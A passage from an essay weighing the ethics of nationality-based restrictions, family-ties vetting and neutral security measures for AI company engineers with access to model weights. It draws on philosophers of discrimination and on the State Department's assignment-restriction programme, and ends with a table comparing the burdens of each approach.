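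Beeghly objects that what is reasonably available depends on the judge's situation, so a sufficiently sheltered bigot could pass the test. A milder version of this problem affects vetting. A company can check on an engineer's brother in Toronto much more easily than on one in Chengdu, and it may refuse the engineer mainly because of what it can't find out. *You Are Not Worth the Risk* (Scholes, 2014) describes the same problem in ordinary hiring, with an employer who rejects every applicant from foreign colleges she has never heard of.

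Benjamin Eidelson, whose view Beeghly also discusses, adds that judgements about people's choices shouldn't disparage their capacity to choose. The senators' warning that Chinese scientists can be compelled to hand over what they know arguably meets this condition, but their claim that Chinese nationals will do so does not.

### What a rule expresses

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, Hellman mainly judges a distinction by whether it demeans the people it affects. According to a review of the book, demeaning someone in her sense requires both power over them and an expression that they deserve less concern or respect than others. In her view, history and context largely determine what a rule expresses, so a rule can be wrong even if it is accurate, and inaccuracy alone can make it merely stupid. The reviewer replies that demeaning treatment isn't wrong unless it also violates someone's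 rights or treats them unfairly.

An AI company clearly has power over its engineers, especially those whose visas depend on their jobs. It is harder to say whether its rule would demean them. Governments commonly reserve diplomatic posts and secret work for citizens. When the United States excludes a Canadian on this basis, it doesn't normally demean them, because the rule treats all foreigners alike.

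A rule that names China would follow a history of US discrimination against people of Asian descent. The United States barred Chinese labourers from immigrating in 1882. During the Second World War it interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens. More recently, many scientists of Chinese descent became afraid to do research during the China Initiative. In KEYT's *Asian American diplomats say discrimination holds them back*, one diplomat complains of a "Where are you really from?" attitude and adds, "We're Americans." A rule against all foreigners would be less tied to this history, but it would exclude many more people who pose no particular risk.

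The company's explanation could make some difference. In a review of Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?*, Hellman (2014) accepts his point that an act can express something negative without expressing that anyone has less moral worth. A notice that the company fears what Beijing might do to its engineers' parents is mainly a criticism of Beijing, whereas calling those engineers infiltrators insults them.

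Lippert-Rasmussen thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it causes, and he gives more weight to harm to people who are badly off. AI engineers are among the best-paid employees in the world, so losing one assignment would count for relatively little. The more serious harm might fall on people who never applied for the job, such as a Chinese shopkeeper whose neighbours become more suspicious. In *Wrongful Discrimination* (2025), he doubts that any single account can explain why discrimination is wrong in every case.

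### Whether unequal results are unfair

Wong was restricted under a programme that considered personal ties. According to Politico's *State Department ends ‘assignment restrictions’ policy that some called discriminatory* (2023), the programme applied to people of all backgrounds and mainly concerned diplomats working on countries they had emigrated from or where they had family or financial relationships. *A Decade-Long Campaign to Reform Assignment Restriction Programs*, published by AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, says that this and two related programmes kept more than 2,000 people from working in or on certain countries.

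The Foreign Service Journal (2024) reports that even after the State Department had lifted more than 60 per cent of the restrictions, Asian Americans were three times as likely as white colleagues to have one. The department gave the data only to Congress, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap came from real differences in family ties. The gap is still the best available evidence of how ties-based vetting might work out at an AI company.

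Philosophers disagree about whether indirect discrimination, which lawyers call disparate impact, is morally wrong. According to Scholes's summary, Richard Arneson sees nothing intrinsically wrong with a policy that we would think justified if we didn't know which groups it hit hardest. Vetting for family ties might well pass that test.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, Hellman's answer is that indirect discrimination can "compound injustice", as when an employer demands qualifications that past discrimination kept a minority from getting. Her concern extends naturally to coercion, since a threat against Lin's mother would be an injustice and the company would be making it a reason to disadvantage Lin.

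Sophia Moreau, another philosopher covered in the encyclopedia, argues that discrimination can take away people's freedom to make decisions without constantly having to treat some trait of theirs as a drawback. If weekly calls to Chengdu count against Lin, she has a reason to phone her mother less. A colleague might hesitate to marry someone with parents in China. A nationality rule doesn't create these pressures, because it depends on citizenship rather than family ties.

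### What neutral measures ask of everyone

Neutral measures spread the burden over the whole staff. Everyone in a sensitive job might have to report foreign contacts and travel, and let the company record every question they ask an internal model. Just Security recommends such records partly because they deter misuse and provide evidence if a company needs to disclose a violation. The records could also reveal that an employee had asked about a medical symptom or a divorce. A questionnaire about relatives intrudes on the privacy of people who don't work for the company and never agreed to it. Nobody has published a measurement of the burden on AI companies' staff.

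Even these rules don't affect everyone equally. An engineer from Ohio who never goes abroad has no travel to report, while Lin has to report every visit to her parents. Schauer's worry about visible traits applies too, because an investigator with two similar alerts may open the one with a Chinese name first. A company could reduce that bias by hiding names until an investigator decides that an alert needs follow-up.

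A considerable advantage of shared burdens is that officials are less likely to impose arbitrary rules if the rules must apply to everyone, as Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949. A chief executive who has to hand over his own phone at the door will probably ask whether the measure is worth it.

Neutral measures can also leave a vulnerable person in danger. If a company gives Lin access to the weights without asking about her family, an officer may have a new reason to threaten her parents.

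### Whether exclusion protects the excluded

Supporters of restrictions can argue that a person barred from a secret is less worth threatening, which is the reason some shops put up a sign saying the staff can't open the safe. The State Department gave this as an official reason for its restrictions. The Hill's *Asian American lawmakers say State’s ‘assignment restrictions’ discriminate* quotes the department's manual, which said they were meant "to prevent potential targeting and harassment by foreign intelligence services". The manual also listed concerns about foreign influence and preference, so protection was only one purpose of the restrictions.

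Excluding people from sensitive jobs protects them from coercion only if the state knows they lack access. It would learn this from a published rule that closes certain jobs to Chinese citizens, but not from a confidential refusal after vetting. An intelligence officer has little reason to believe an engineer who denies having access, since someone with access would say the same. There is no public evidence about how well foreign intelligence services know who has access to what inside AI companies.

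Suppose a company employs 200 Chinese citizens, eight of whom can copy model weights. An officer trying to coerce one of them, who doesn't know which eight have access, has a 4 per cent chance of picking the right person and may not think the attempt worthwhile. If he can identify the eight, they are in real danger, and a public ban on their access would make them much less useful to him. The ban would do little for the other 192, who had no access.

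The ban could also make some people less safe. The eight would still know research ideas worth extracting, and naturalised colleagues with parents in China would become more attractive targets. Someone on a standard work visa who loses their job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If they return to China, its government can threaten them directly.

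Two-person approval can protect people in a similar way without excluding anyone, and a company can announce it. However, it does much less to protect someone who carries a valuable idea in their head.

Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024) argue in *Paternalistic Discrimination* that restricting one group for its own good can be disrespectful even if it leaves the group's members better off, because it denies them a power over their own lives that others keep. They accept that such restrictions can be justified, because when groups face unequal risks, an employer may have to choose between protecting them equally and respecting their choices equally. Their objection is weaker here than in most cases, since Lin's parents would share the danger and didn't choose her job.

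A company could avoid much of this dilemma by letting any employee privately decline sensitive access without losing pay or seniority. A company that bars people who would rather take the risk is mainly protecting itself. It may have good reason to, but it shouldn't present the ban as a favour to them.

### How the burdens compare

Whether someone can challenge a decision depends on the reason for it. A person barred for being a Chinese citizen has little to dispute unless the company grants exceptions, but someone refused because of family ties can argue that the reviewer misjudged them, though only if the company gives its reasons. It also matters that someone independent hears the appeal. Critics told The Hill that appeals at the State Department went back to the office that had imposed the restriction. In March 2023 the department announced an end to new restrictions and a process for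 appealing existing ones, and The Foreign Service Journal reports that the department's appeals panel now includes the civil rights office.

| Position | Who loses work | Who is watched | Who remains exposed to threats | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral measures | few people, mainly those who won't accept the conditions | everyone in a sensitive role | anyone whose relatives a state can reach, though each can deliver less | anyone accused of breaking a rule, if the company has a procedure |
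| Nationality-based restrictions | citizens of the listed countries, in the closed roles | whoever the company's other controls cover | naturalised staff with family in those countries, and excluded staff who know valuable ideas | almost nobody, unless the company grants exceptions |
| Ties-based vetting | people with close family under a hostile state, whatever their citizenship | everyone in the vetted roles, along with the relatives they list | people whose ties the review misses, and refused staff if the state doesn't know they lack access | anyone refused, if they learn the reasons and someone independent hears the case |
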